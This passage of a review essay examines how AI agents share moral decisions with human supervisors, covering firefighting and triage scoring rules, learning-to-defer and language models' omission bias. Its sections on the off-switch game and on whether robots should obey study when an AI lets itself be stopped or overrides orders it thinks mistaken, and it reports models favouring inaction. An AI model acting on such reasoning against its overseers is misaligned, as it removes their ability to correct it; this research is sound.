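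However, the additions often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content differently, but they cannot rule out that some moral content changed too. This is hard to tell because they matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and then averaged the similarity scores. If nine features matched at 0.88 and the tenth at only 0.60, the mean would still be 0.85, even if the tenth feature was that a child was in the next room of a burning building.

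Kilov and colleagues also point out that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but does not prove it, since a model that gave the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score for stability. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. It attributes this worry to Haas and colleagues and calls it the "facsimile problem".

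 *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to test for such commitments through structural conditions on a model's judgements, without a human benchmark.

A model may also recognise a feature without acting on it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, had earlier used the same kind of emotional stories to test moral choices. Unpleasant stories made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule, even in clear cases. Three of their four models were small, so the result may not apply to the larger ones that Kilov and colleagues tested. But both findings could also apply to one model, which might list the right features and still choose badly.

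An allocating agent would also need to turn the list of features into a score. Counting them would be unreliable, since irrelevant additions changed the count. In the 2025 study, Kilov and colleagues had the models assign weights totalling 100 to the features of each case. These weights show which features matter most within a case, but they can't be used to compare the importance of different cases, because a trivial case and a grave one both total 100.

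### How recognition fails

The rescue equation leaves out whether the agent has already put out a big fire, even though doing so can make it safe to send a crew into excessive heat. With 40 minutes left and a victim far from the source, the score is therefore 4.47 whether or not the crew can enter safely. The equation also leaves out the number of victims. The decision about whether to keep searching does take this number into account, but several victims add only 0.02 points more than one.

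Verhagen and colleagues argue that keeping only statistically significant predictors ensured that the models reflected meaningful factors instead of an arbitrary set. Significance testing can only remove features from the firefighters' list, as it did with the duration of the fire, so any feature missing from the list stays missing. It can also remove a feature that matters only rarely, or only to a few raters.

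Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a situation 6 and the other half give it 2, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had given it 4. The first situation may deserve a person's attention more, because people disagree about whether it is serious. Verhagen and colleagues do not report how far their raters disagreed. In one of the kidney cases that Boerstler and colleagues used, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet individual participants gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time. Judged by the average alone, people would seem nearly indifferent, although most of them had a fairly consistent view.

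Even a single person's view may not be stable. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the information. Among the 52 people in their larger study, answers to easy cases were at least 99% stable, but people departed from their usual answer to the controversial cases 12 to 14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness was not the main reason.

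Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the cases involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for those whose answers and decision-making were unstable.

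It is unclear how an agent should respond to such changes. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features over time, while others varied more randomly. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but that choices alone do not reveal the cause. The firefighting survey collected ratings on a single occasion, so it could not detect either kind of change. The percentages from the kidney studies may not apply to it, because choosing between patients is different from rating how sensitive a situation is. Still, participants in those studies were least consistent about the hard cases, which are the ones an allocating agent most needs to recognise.

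The agent may also meet situations unlike those in the survey. In both versions of the rescue question, the building would collapse in 30 minutes, so the weight for time must come from the follow-up answers, in which raters imagined other values. The simulation starts with 150 minutes left, when the rescue equation gives −1.03 for a victim far from the source in excessive heat, which is below the bottom of the scale. A low score makes some sense when there is plenty of time, but a negative one shows that the equation is being used outside its intended range.

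The temperature causes a similar mismatch. In the simulation it is either close to the safety threshold or above it, but the rescue equation only distinguishes temperatures below the threshold from those above it. The programmers therefore had to treat "close" as either below or above, and this choice changes the score by 1.91 points.

The people affected by a decision may have had no say in the score. Firefighters chose the features and 54 raters determined the weights, but Verhagen and colleagues do not say who the raters were or report asking fire survivors or victims' families. A survivor might have said it matters whether a victim is conscious or can follow instructions. Asking more people the same questions would not have revealed this, because the raters could only change the values of features already on the list.

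### The case for a simple model

Verhagen and colleagues wanted to study how people respond to an agent's autonomy and explanations, so they needed a reasonable, interpretable model rather than the best possible detector. They acknowledge that the model simplifies real firefighting, but defend it as grounded in the judgement of expert firefighters.

An advantage of the rescue equation is that people can interpret it. A fire officer who reads it can ask why being close to the fire lowers the score, or why extinguishing a big fire makes no difference, and can request a correction before anyone uses the agent. By contrast, Kilov and colleagues needed 1,000 cases to establish that a language model's lists of features were fairly stable, and they still could not say whether the lists were right.

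The researchers also argue that the method can be used in other fields, even though the equations are specific to firefighting. A hospital could ask its own experts which features matter, collect ratings of structured scenarios and fit new equations. It would then need to check how well those equations predict ratings of situations that were not used to fit them. Verhagen and colleagues do not report this result for their own equations.

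## When the agent decides and when the human does

The allocation threshold matters as much as the score in determining which decisions reach the supervisor. Verhagen and colleagues chose their threshold using the same survey they used for the scores. The raters had also stated how comfortable they would be if an agent made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). In a linear regression, comfort turned negative at a score of 4.2.

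The researchers compared a less autonomous agent, with a threshold of 3.5, to a more autonomous one, with a threshold of 5.0. Both thresholds are round numbers roughly equally far from the comfort limit of 4.2. The less autonomous agent passed about 71% of decisions to its supervisor, and the more autonomous one about 19%.

The following table applies both thresholds to five situations, using the equations from the survey.

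| Decision | Situation | Score | 3.5 agent | 5.0 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a crew to rescue a critically injured victim | 40 minutes to collapse, too hot, victim far from the fire source | 4.47 | Passes it on | Keeps it |
| Send a crew to rescue a critically injured victim | 25 minutes to collapse, otherwise the same | 5.22 | Passes it on | Passes it on |
| Send a crew to locate the fire source | 120 minutes to collapse, temperature close to the limit, number of victims unclear | 3.45 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
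| Keep searching or contain the fire | 100 minutes to collapse, several victims, source unknown | 5.61 | Passes it on | Passes it on |
| Keep searching or contain the fire | 100 minutes to collapse, number of victims unknown, source unknown | 4.70 | Passes it on | Keeps it |

The 5.0 agent keeps a rescue decision that scores 4.47, although the average rater would not have been comfortable leaving that decision to it. When the building is too hot and the victim is far from the source, the rescue score is 6.47 − 0.050R, where R is the number of minutes to collapse. The score passes 4.2 with about 45 minutes left and 5.0 with about 29 minutes left. Between those times, the 5.0 agent keeps every such decision unless the supervisor takes it back. The simulated temperature is already above the safety limit by then, having passed it with 50 minutes left, so this can happen whenever the robot finds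 a critically injured victim in that period. Each simulated minute lasts six seconds, so the period lasts about a minute and a half in real time.

The 5.0 agent also hands the supervisor the choice between searching and containing the fire when it knows that several people are inside. It keeps that choice when it doesn't know how many there are, because the score then never rises above 4.80 in the simulation. The rescue score has a similar ceiling of 4.56 when the temperature is below the safety limit, so the 5.0 agent would keep the rescue decision even if the building were about to collapse. Such ceilings can keep a whole class of situations from reaching the supervisor, so anyone setting a threshold should check for them.

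The comfort limit is also hard to interpret. One rater may be uncomfortable because they expect the agent to choose badly, and another because they think a machine should not make such a choice at all. A better agent might reassure the first rater but not the second. The survey asked how comfortable people were with an agent deciding, but not whether they would prefer a human decision several minutes later. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that 4.2 is subjective, since there is no absolute standard for when a person should decide, but they defend it as based on human judgements rather than chosen arbitrarily. They also suspect that people would not want an agent that passed nearly every decision to a human.

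### The cost of passing a decision on

Passing a decision on may prevent a mistake, but it takes up the supervisor's attention and delays the decision. A simple rule can weigh these effects against each other using five quantities:

- eA is the probability that the agent decides wrongly.
- eH is the probability that the human decides wrongly.
- L is the stakes, meaning the loss from a wrong decision.
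- W is the workload cost of the human's time and attention.
- H is the harm from the delay while the human takes over and decides.

If the agent keeps the decision, the expected cost is eA × L. If it passes the decision on, the expected cost is eH × L + W + H. The agent should therefore keep the decision when

(eA − eH)L < W + H

The left side is the expected loss that a handover would prevent, and the right side is what the handover would cost.

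As an illustration, suppose the agent errs in 10% of cases and the supervisor in 4%, a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 units, and using the supervisor's attention causes a loss of 1. Passing the decision to the supervisor prevents an expected loss of (0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 6. If the delay causes a loss of 2, the handover causes a total loss of 3, so the agent should pass the decision on. If the delay causes a loss of 8 with the same stakes and error rates, the total is 9, so the agent should keep the decision.

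Solving the rule for L gives the stakes at which the agent should start passing decisions on:

L = (W + H) / (eA − eH)

With the shorter delay this is 3/0.06 = 50, and with the longer one it is 9/0.06 = 150. A single fixed threshold therefore makes sense only if the error rates, the workload burden and the harm from delay stay about the same from case to case. A moral sensitivity score is at best a proxy for L, and it doesn't measure how reliable the agent is, how tired the supervisor is, or how long the victim can wait.

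These omissions can change the answer. If the supervisor has just handled a dozen decisions in a row and now errs in 8% of cases, handing over the decision prevents an expected loss of only 2, which is less than the loss from even the shorter handover. If the agent were at least as reliable as the supervisor, the formula would give no threshold, and the agent should keep the decision however high the stakes.

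In the rescue case, the sensitivity score rises as the building approaches collapse, but the harm from delay probably rises too. The 5.0 agent keeps the decision with 40 minutes left and passes it to a supervisor with 25 minutes left, when the supervisor has less time to think. This could still be right if the stakes rise faster than the harm from delay, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

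The supervisor's power to override the agent can change which option is better only if the supervisor uses it selectively, for example by taking back mostly the decisions the agent would get wrong. If the supervisor takes back half of the decisions the agent keeps at random, the expected loss from keeping a decision is halfway between the loss expected when the agent decides and the loss expected when the human decides. Keeping the decision is therefore still better whenever the agent's expected loss is lower than the human's. To override selectively, the supervisor has to follow the agent's work closely, which uses up the attention that the scheme was meant to save.

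The rule also needs estimates of each party's reliability. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) propose that team members rate one another during a mission on capability, predictability and integrity. Capability includes whether a teammate is free and in the right place, which affects the delay. Predictability is the probability that a teammate will succeed, which is closely related to the error rates in the rule. Integrity includes staying within the team's moral and legal limits. If the most suitable teammate has a low rating, the task may go to the next most suitable one. The researchers tested this on four simulated agents in a maze, so they did not show that people under pressure would rate an agent accurately.

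### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a machine learning method that estimates such differences in reliability from past cases. The model learns both what to predict and when to leave the prediction to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, developed the method from rejection learning, in which a model declines to predict when it isn't confident enough. Rejection learning applies the same penalty every time the model declines, which they prove is equivalent to assuming that the person who takes over does equally well on every case. Learning to defer replaces this fixed penalty with the person's actual loss on each case.

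Suppose a model is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. Rejection learning would have it pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at detecting them. In that situation, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. The firefighting agents' thresholds likewise don't account for where the supervisor is strong or weak, and they don't account for the agent's confidence in its own choice either.

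Madras and colleagues treat the human decision-maker as a fixed "black box" with information the model does not have. They used real records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend, but simulated the human with a second model. In one test, they flipped the simulated person's predictions about younger defendants 30% of the time. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the model deferred more often on older defendants, where the simulated person was still reliable.

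*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that, when every error counts equally, the best possible rule is for the model to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The paper also allows for an extra cost of consulting the expert, which can vary by case. If that cost is (W + H)/L, the rule becomes the cost rule above, apart from ties. The designers need only past cases with the correct answers and samples of the expert's decisions, so they don't have to specify the expert's error rate.

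Their experiments show why the two parts should be trained together. A model with little data or capacity can then concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. In a test with 2,000 training images, joint training gave the combined system an accuracy of 70%. Training the model separately and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the expert's gave 62%. Most of the experts were artificial. The test closest to real human judgement used labels from 50 crowdworkers for each image. An average annotator, simulated by sampling from those labels, was right about 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, with the model handling about half of the images.

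Another of their tests shows that checking an agent and its supervisor separately can miss unfairness in how they work together. A classifier built to detect hate speech and offensive language wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false positive rates. For the simulated expert, the gap was 0.03. But when a rule gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the gap grew to 0.449, about twice the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag report that their own method did not reduce the gap significantly. A firefighting team could have the same problem if its allocation rule left the agent with the cases in which it treats some victims worse than others.

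Researchers have since extended the method in ways that would matter to a real team. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes versions for several experts, for numerical predictions and for models that perform several tasks. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) adds a budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for controlling how the workload is distributed. Such control matters because a rule that always chose the more accurate party could send too many decisions to a good supervisor.

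Learning to defer needs correct answers to learn from, which is a harder problem for moral decisions. Records can show whether a defendant was caught reoffending, and a biopsy can show whether a mole was melanoma. But after a rescue, nobody knows what would have happened if the crew had waited, and even a good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right. Designers could use firefighting guidelines or an expert panel's verdicts as the correct answers, but the "error rate" would then measure how often the agent disagreed with the guidelines or the panel, even when the panel was wrong.

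### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent may have all the relevant facts and still not know what the people it works for would prefer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent has reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off has a value of 0.

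Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops the robot when the action would be harmful. Waiting therefore gains 4, even though the robot estimates that the action is probably good.

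Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain can disappear if the human is less reliable. If the human in the example allowed half of all actions at random, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a large off switch.

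They also derive a formula for the gain from waiting, Δ, for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

The robot's belief about an action's value U has mean μ and variance σ². The human allows the action with probability π(U), and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is most valuable when the robot is very unsure and the human is good at telling better actions from worse ones. It is less valuable when the robot is confident and the human often overrules it for no good reason.

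The game has no penalty for waiting. In the example with the perfect human, a penalty of 5 would reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 3, and acting at once would be better. A delay during a fire could easily do that much harm. The game also consists of a single decision, and the robot can learn about the human's preferences only by waiting. A real robot might get the same information from guidelines or earlier missions.

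Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, because people will find an overconfident agent difficult to correct and an underconfident one of little use. The firefighting agents allocate decisions using a single score, which does not represent this uncertainty. An agent that was certain of a score of 4.5 would act like one that thought 3.0 and 6.0 equally likely. With a threshold of 5.0, both would keep the decision, even though in the second case there is a 50% chance that the situation's sensitivity is 6.0, the maximum on the scale.

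*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines orders that a robot has reason to think are mistaken. It assumes that the robot and the human want the same outcome, but only the human knows exactly what that is. The robot can learn about it from the human's orders, some of which are bad. Under these assumptions, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, because it can infer what the human wants and ignore orders that don't serve it. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human never makes a mistake.

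This argument for autonomy depends heavily on the robot's model. In simulations, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the human obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. The researchers recommend including more features in the model rather than fewer and, for now, erring on the side of obedience. This advice applies to the rescue equation, which leaves out whether the agent has already put out a big fire. A supervisor who takes back a decision with a low score may know something the equation doesn't include.

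Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. A firefighting team could do something similar during training exercises. If supervisors kept taking back decisions that the agent had scored as routine, the team could lower the threshold until someone found out why.

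### Asking, waiting and deciding anyway

With a threshold, the agent can only keep a decision or pass it on. But a supervisor may not answer, and the agent then has to do something. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) replace the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that depends on what happens. Some steps transfer the decision from the agent to a person or back again. Others change the agent's arrangements with its team to limit the harm from waiting. For example, an office assistant that does not know whether its user will attend a meeting might ask the user, postpone the meeting if no answer comes, and ask again.

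We can calculate the advantage of a sequence with the same illustrative agent and supervisor as before. The agent's mistakes cause an average loss of 10, and the supervisor's cause an average loss of 4. Using the supervisor's attention adds a loss of 1, and each minute of delay adds 2. In this example, there is a 60% chance that the supervisor answers after one minute; otherwise, they answer after five.

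| Strategy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 10 |
| The agent asks and waits for an answer | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 15 = 10.2 |
| The agent asks, waits one minute, then decides if there is no answer | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9 |

Asking with a time limit is the best of the three options, and asking and waiting indefinitely is the worst. An agent that could only keep the decision or hand it over permanently could not choose the best option. In the burning building, the agent could also start putting out a big fire while it waited, which might make the supervisor's decision easier.

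Scerri and colleagues choose between such strategies with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each action has a penalty and leads to new situations with certain probabilities. They used this method in a real system of agents that helped a research group with its daily activities. The method assumes that designers can put numbers on how bad a wrong decision, a delay or poor coordination within the team would be. This may be feasible for a missed meeting, where people can say roughly how much time they wasted, but few people would agree on how many minutes of delay are as bad as a given risk to a firefighter.

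*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using similar strategies to govern when present-day agents act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. The models would have to account for what the agent is permitted to do, whether people are available, and whether an action is reversible. Including reversibility would also improve the cost rule. If a supervisor can undo the agent's decision a minute later, a mistake does less harm, and the agent has more reason to act first and report afterwards. For example, the supervisor can send the robot back to searching after it has switched to containing the fire, but may be unable to recall a crew before the building collapses.

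### Decisions reserved for people

All of these methods let the agent keep a grave decision if it is accurate enough, or if waiting would do enough harm. Many people would reject that. One participant in the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues said they took a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions." This objection is about who should decide, so a lower error rate would not address it. Misselhorn would likewise reserve the rescue decision for a person.

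The objection has some force even for someone who cares about outcomes. A firefighter ordered into a burning building may want the order to come from someone who understands what it means to risk a life and who will have to answer for it. The agent can do neither, even if its orders are right more often. If firefighters are hurt, their families can ask a human supervisor why the risk seemed worth taking, but the agent could explain its decision only as a list of features and weights.

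One way to include this in the cost rule is to add a penalty, P, for leaving the decision to the wrong party. The agent would then keep the decision only if

(eA − eH)L + P < W + H

In the earlier example with the longer delay, the left side was 6 and the right side 9, so the agent kept the decision. A penalty of 4 raises the left side to 10, so the agent passes the decision to the human. But a long enough delay would still outweigh any finite penalty. Someone who thinks that people should make certain decisions whatever the consequences would remove those decisions from the calculation instead of adding a penalty.

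One objection to reserving decisions for people is that this also does harm. The injured victim has to wait while the supervisor reads the message, and the building may collapse in the meantime. If every grave decision goes to one person, they may have to make several at once, and their error rate could rise above the agent's. A strict rule protects the principle that a person decides, but the delay endangers victims and firefighters. Supporters of the rule could answer that the brigade should employ more supervisors. That would reduce overload, but it wouldn't help when a decision has to be made within seconds.

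One compromise is for people to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. For example, the fire brigade could let only the supervisor send in a crew, and instruct the agent to keep fighting the fire if the supervisor doesn't answer. This default would be safe for the crew but not for the victim. Alternatively, the brigade could authorise the agent to send in a crew if the supervisor hasn't answered within a minute and the temperature is below the safety limit.

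This compromise satisfies the objection only if approving a policy counts as deciding. An officer who approves the instruction has considered the kind of case and accepted the risk, but knows nothing about the particular victim or crew. Someone who thinks that a person must weigh the actual lives at stake would have to reject the compromise and accept that some victims will die while the agent waits for an answer.

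## How the agent comes to make ethically undesirable choices

An agent can choose badly even when it was right to keep a decision rather than hand it to a human. How it goes wrong depends partly on how its designers built it to choose.

Van der Waa and colleagues described the main options in 2020. The simplest is to constrain the agent's actions or surroundings so that certain moral decisions never arise. For example, a fire brigade could build its robot so that it cannot order a crew into the building. This works however badly the agent reasons, but it does not help the agent choose among the remaining actions. The robot would still have to choose between evacuating a mildly injured victim and putting out the fire.

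Designers can also program explicit principles, such as a rule that the sickest patient gets the bed, but people from different cultures or philosophical traditions may disagree on them. A principle may also be too abstract to apply to a real case or too rigid to fit new conditions. Even with a sound principle, an agent can do harm if it wrongly predicts the effects of its actions.

The agent can also learn values from people, for instance by working through dilemmas with ethicists or inferring preferences from people's behaviour. The designers then don't have to write out every principle, but the agent may copy people's mistakes. A hybrid agent uses both written principles and learned values. The 2021 triage agent is a simple example, because it combines a fixed rule about symptoms with preferences the doctor states in a questionnaire.

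### The triage agent's scoring rule

The triage agent sends each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, using a rule that van der Waa and colleagues published in full. The agent starts with a base score of 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average ones and 1 for mild ones, then adjusts it for the patient's age, profession, gender and family situation. For each of these, the doctor has either given no priority or favoured one group, such as patients under 60. A patient in the favoured group gains 0.25 and any other patient loses 0.25. A total of 2.5 or more means intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and anything lower means home.

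Suppose the doctor favours patients under 60, medical staff and parents, and gives no priority by gender. The rule then gives these results for two patients:

| | Retired teacher, 70, no children | Nurse, 35, two children |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Severe: 3 | Average: 2 |
| Age | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Profession | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Family situation | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Care | Ward | Intensive care |

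Under the published rule, the sicker patient gets less care, although van der Waa and colleagues do not report that this happened in their experiment. The agent passes a decision to the doctor only when patients tie for a last bed, so it would keep both of these decisions. The doctor could take them back, but would first have to notice them.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who ran a later version of the experiment with 21 people, note that sending a severely ill patient anywhere but intensive care may break the triage guidelines by unjustly withholding essential care. Sending a moderately ill patient to intensive care may also break them, because a sicker patient may need the bed later.

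The doctor might not have wanted this result either. Someone who favours patients under 60 may mean only that age should decide between two equally ill people, while someone else may think age should sometimes outweigh illness. Both would choose the same answer in the questionnaire, so the agent would add or subtract the same 0.25.

The number of preferences also affects who decides. If the doctor had favoured only patients under 60 and medical staff, the teacher and the nurse would both have scored 2.5. Both would qualify for intensive care, and if only one bed were left, the agent would pass the choice to the doctor. A third preference breaks this tie, so the agent decides alone, and the doctor is not told that answering one more question had this effect. With the third preference, the teacher would go to the ward even if every intensive care bed were empty, because the agent compares each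 score with a fixed limit.

A doctor could still defend the result if, on reflection, they believed the nurse should come first because she can return to work and treat others. The choice would then fit the doctor's considered values, though it might break the guidelines.

Van den Bosch and colleagues used a different rule that also includes physical fitness. Their agent scores the patient from −1 to +1 on each of five characteristics and adds the average to the base score. Intensive care requires a total of 3, and the ward requires 2. If the teacher and the nurse are both of average fitness and the nurse is married, each scores 2.5. This agent leaves the decision to the doctor when patients' scores differ by 0.5 or less, so the doctor would decide between these two if they were waiting together.

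But this rule also lets social characteristics determine care. In Van den Bosch and colleagues' example of the calculation, a participant favours older patients, women, married people and care workers. A 28-year-old single male librarian and a 62-year-old married female nurse have equally severe symptoms and equally low fitness. He scores 1.2 and goes home, while she scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed. The agent does not involve the doctor because the gap between the scores is too wide.

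### Missed sensitivity and mistaken values

The case of the teacher and the nurse combines two routes to a bad choice, because the agent misses that the decision is sensitive and relies on a poor model of the doctor's values. Since the agent uses the same scores to choose and to look for ties, one error can both cause a bad choice and hide it. The bonus points that move the nurse into intensive care also separate her score from the teacher's, so the agent finds no tie and does not alert the doctor. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that if the agent's explanations are also inaccurate, people cannot spot the faulty allocation, and the agent ends up making moral decisions that nobody designed it to make.

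There is some evidence that a short questionnaire is a poor way to elicit values. In the experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, people without medical training played a doctor. They first triaged 16 patients alone, then answered questions about the same four social characteristics. The researchers scored each triage decision +1 if it fitted the person's stated values, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it did neither. The decisions people made alone averaged −0.02, so they showed no relation to the values people stated just afterwards.

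The participants may have had no firm views on whether factors such as marriage should matter. The short patient descriptions may also have been too abstract to engage their moral feelings. Van den Bosch and colleagues think the main problem was their method of asking people directly, which did not make them reflect deeply.

The scoring may also have been too crude. When the agent triaged every patient on its own, it averaged −0.14, even though it used the stated values in its calculations. The result therefore does not prove that the questionnaire got people's values wrong, but it gives designers little reason to assume that a few direct questions will predict a doctor's choices at the bedside.

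### When instructions do not settle the case

Even accurate values may not settle every case. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe guidelines that favour younger patients over older ones and fitter patients over less fit ones. They give no clear answer when the older of two patients is fitter. A doctor would probably notice the gap and think again or ask a colleague, but an agent has to improvise, and its choice might not match what the doctor would want.

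A scoring rule can hide this improvisation because it always produces a number. Suppose that two patients have severe symptoms, the doctor has stated no preferences, and neither patient works in health care. One is 70 and very fit, and the other is 30 and very unfit. Under the 2025 rule, their scores are:

- 3 + (1 − 0.5)/5 = 3.1 for the older patient, who goes to intensive care;
- 3 + (−1 + 0.5)/5 = 2.9 for the younger patient, who goes to the ward.

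The older patient ranks higher because the designers gave extreme fitness a full point and these ages only half a point. If the two had counted equally, the patients would have tied. Someone reading the scores could easily mistake this choice of scale for a considered judgement about age and fitness. If the patients were waiting together, the agent would send both to the doctor because their scores are close, but if they arrived an hour apart, it would decide each case alone.

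In the experiment, the agent that triaged all patients on its own followed the guidelines significantly less often than the teams in which people could make decisions, but not significantly less often than people working without an agent. The comparison is only rough, because a medical expert judged in advance which choices were acceptable for each patient, without considering how many beds were left.

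### Ordinary decisions that use up the options

A team can also reach a bad outcome through decisions that each seem unremarkable. The 2025 simulation has three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. If the first three patients arrive separately and each scores above 3, the agent gives each an intensive care bed without involving the doctor, because there is no shortage yet and no tie. If a fourth patient then arrives who is sicker than any of them, no intensive care bed is left.

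This agent alerts the doctor when it has to give someone less care than their score calls for, but by then the intensive care beds are full. Although the doctor formally makes the sensitive decision, the agent's earlier decisions have already removed the best option. Some of the health professionals who tried the 2021 agent noticed that its decisions limited their own in this way.

Van den Bosch and colleagues describe participants who seemed to look ahead, putting some severely ill but fairly fit patients on the ward to save intensive care beds for people who might need them more. This could break the guidelines for one patient and still help the group as a whole. The researchers could not confirm from their data that participants used this strategy, but it shows how a doctor's goals may change within a single shift. The agents couldn't follow such a change, so values that were accurate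 at the start of the shift could be out of date before it ended.

In a fire, a robot can use up time in the same way. Each decision to search another room may be reasonable, but every search leaves fewer minutes before the building collapses. By the time the robot finds a critically injured victim and passes the rescue decision to the supervisor, it may be too late to put out a big fire before the rescue.

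### Decisions that nobody makes

Van der Waa and colleagues point out that when a supervisor misses a moral decision, the agent makes it implicitly by carrying on.

A default can also contain a moral principle that nobody chose. For example, when two patients are tied for the last bed, the autonomous triage agent gives it to whoever arrived first. Some people would consider this fair, while others would object that it favors patients who live near the hospital. The doctors' questionnaire did not ask about it. The programmers needed a way to break ties, and order of arrival was easy to program.

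Leaving a decision open can also cause harm. In the 2021 simulation, patients received no care until someone triaged them, and their health got worse while they waited. An agent that passes two patients with equal priority to a busy doctor avoids choosing between them, but both may deteriorate before the doctor sees them.

### Language models that favour inaction

The firefighting and triage agents follow fixed rules, so people can find a bad default by reading them. If a team used a language model to make the retained decisions, the model could favour inaction even if nobody programmed it to. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for this tendency, called omission bias.

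Each of 218 moral dilemmas had two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who wants the deer to die quickly should answer yes and then no, while someone who wants it to live should answer no and then yes. Answering no both times means choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer.

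The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which each model answered in each way.

| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
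| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model favoured inaction less than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured inaction least of all, but it often made the opposite mistake and intervened both times, so it chose outcomes less consistently than Llama 3.1 70B.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary decisions, because Lee and colleagues selected difficult dilemmas. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the dilemmas in which at least two of the five consistently chose opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models answered no both times in about 30% of cases on the selected dilemmas, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

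Whether this is a bias depends on a moral question. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a bystander who thinks it wrong to interfere could sensibly answer no both times. This defence is weaker for someone who is responsible for the outcome. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would let an operation go ahead if the hospital had already scheduled it, but would advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient. The medical reasons are identical, and the doctor is responsible for the patient either way. An agent that has kept a decision for itself is in a similar position to the doctor.

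In a fire, such a model might advise against sending a crew in, but also against recalling a crew already on its way, even if the heat and the victim were the same. Whether firefighters took the risk would then depend on whether someone had already sent them when the model was consulted. A human supervisor might have the same tendency, but according to Lee and colleagues, an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used 13 pairs of cases and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people.

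More deliberation does not always help. When the researchers asked the models to give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, the average omission bias increased. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which starts by favouring inaction may use the extra reasoning to justify it.

### Language models that change with the wording

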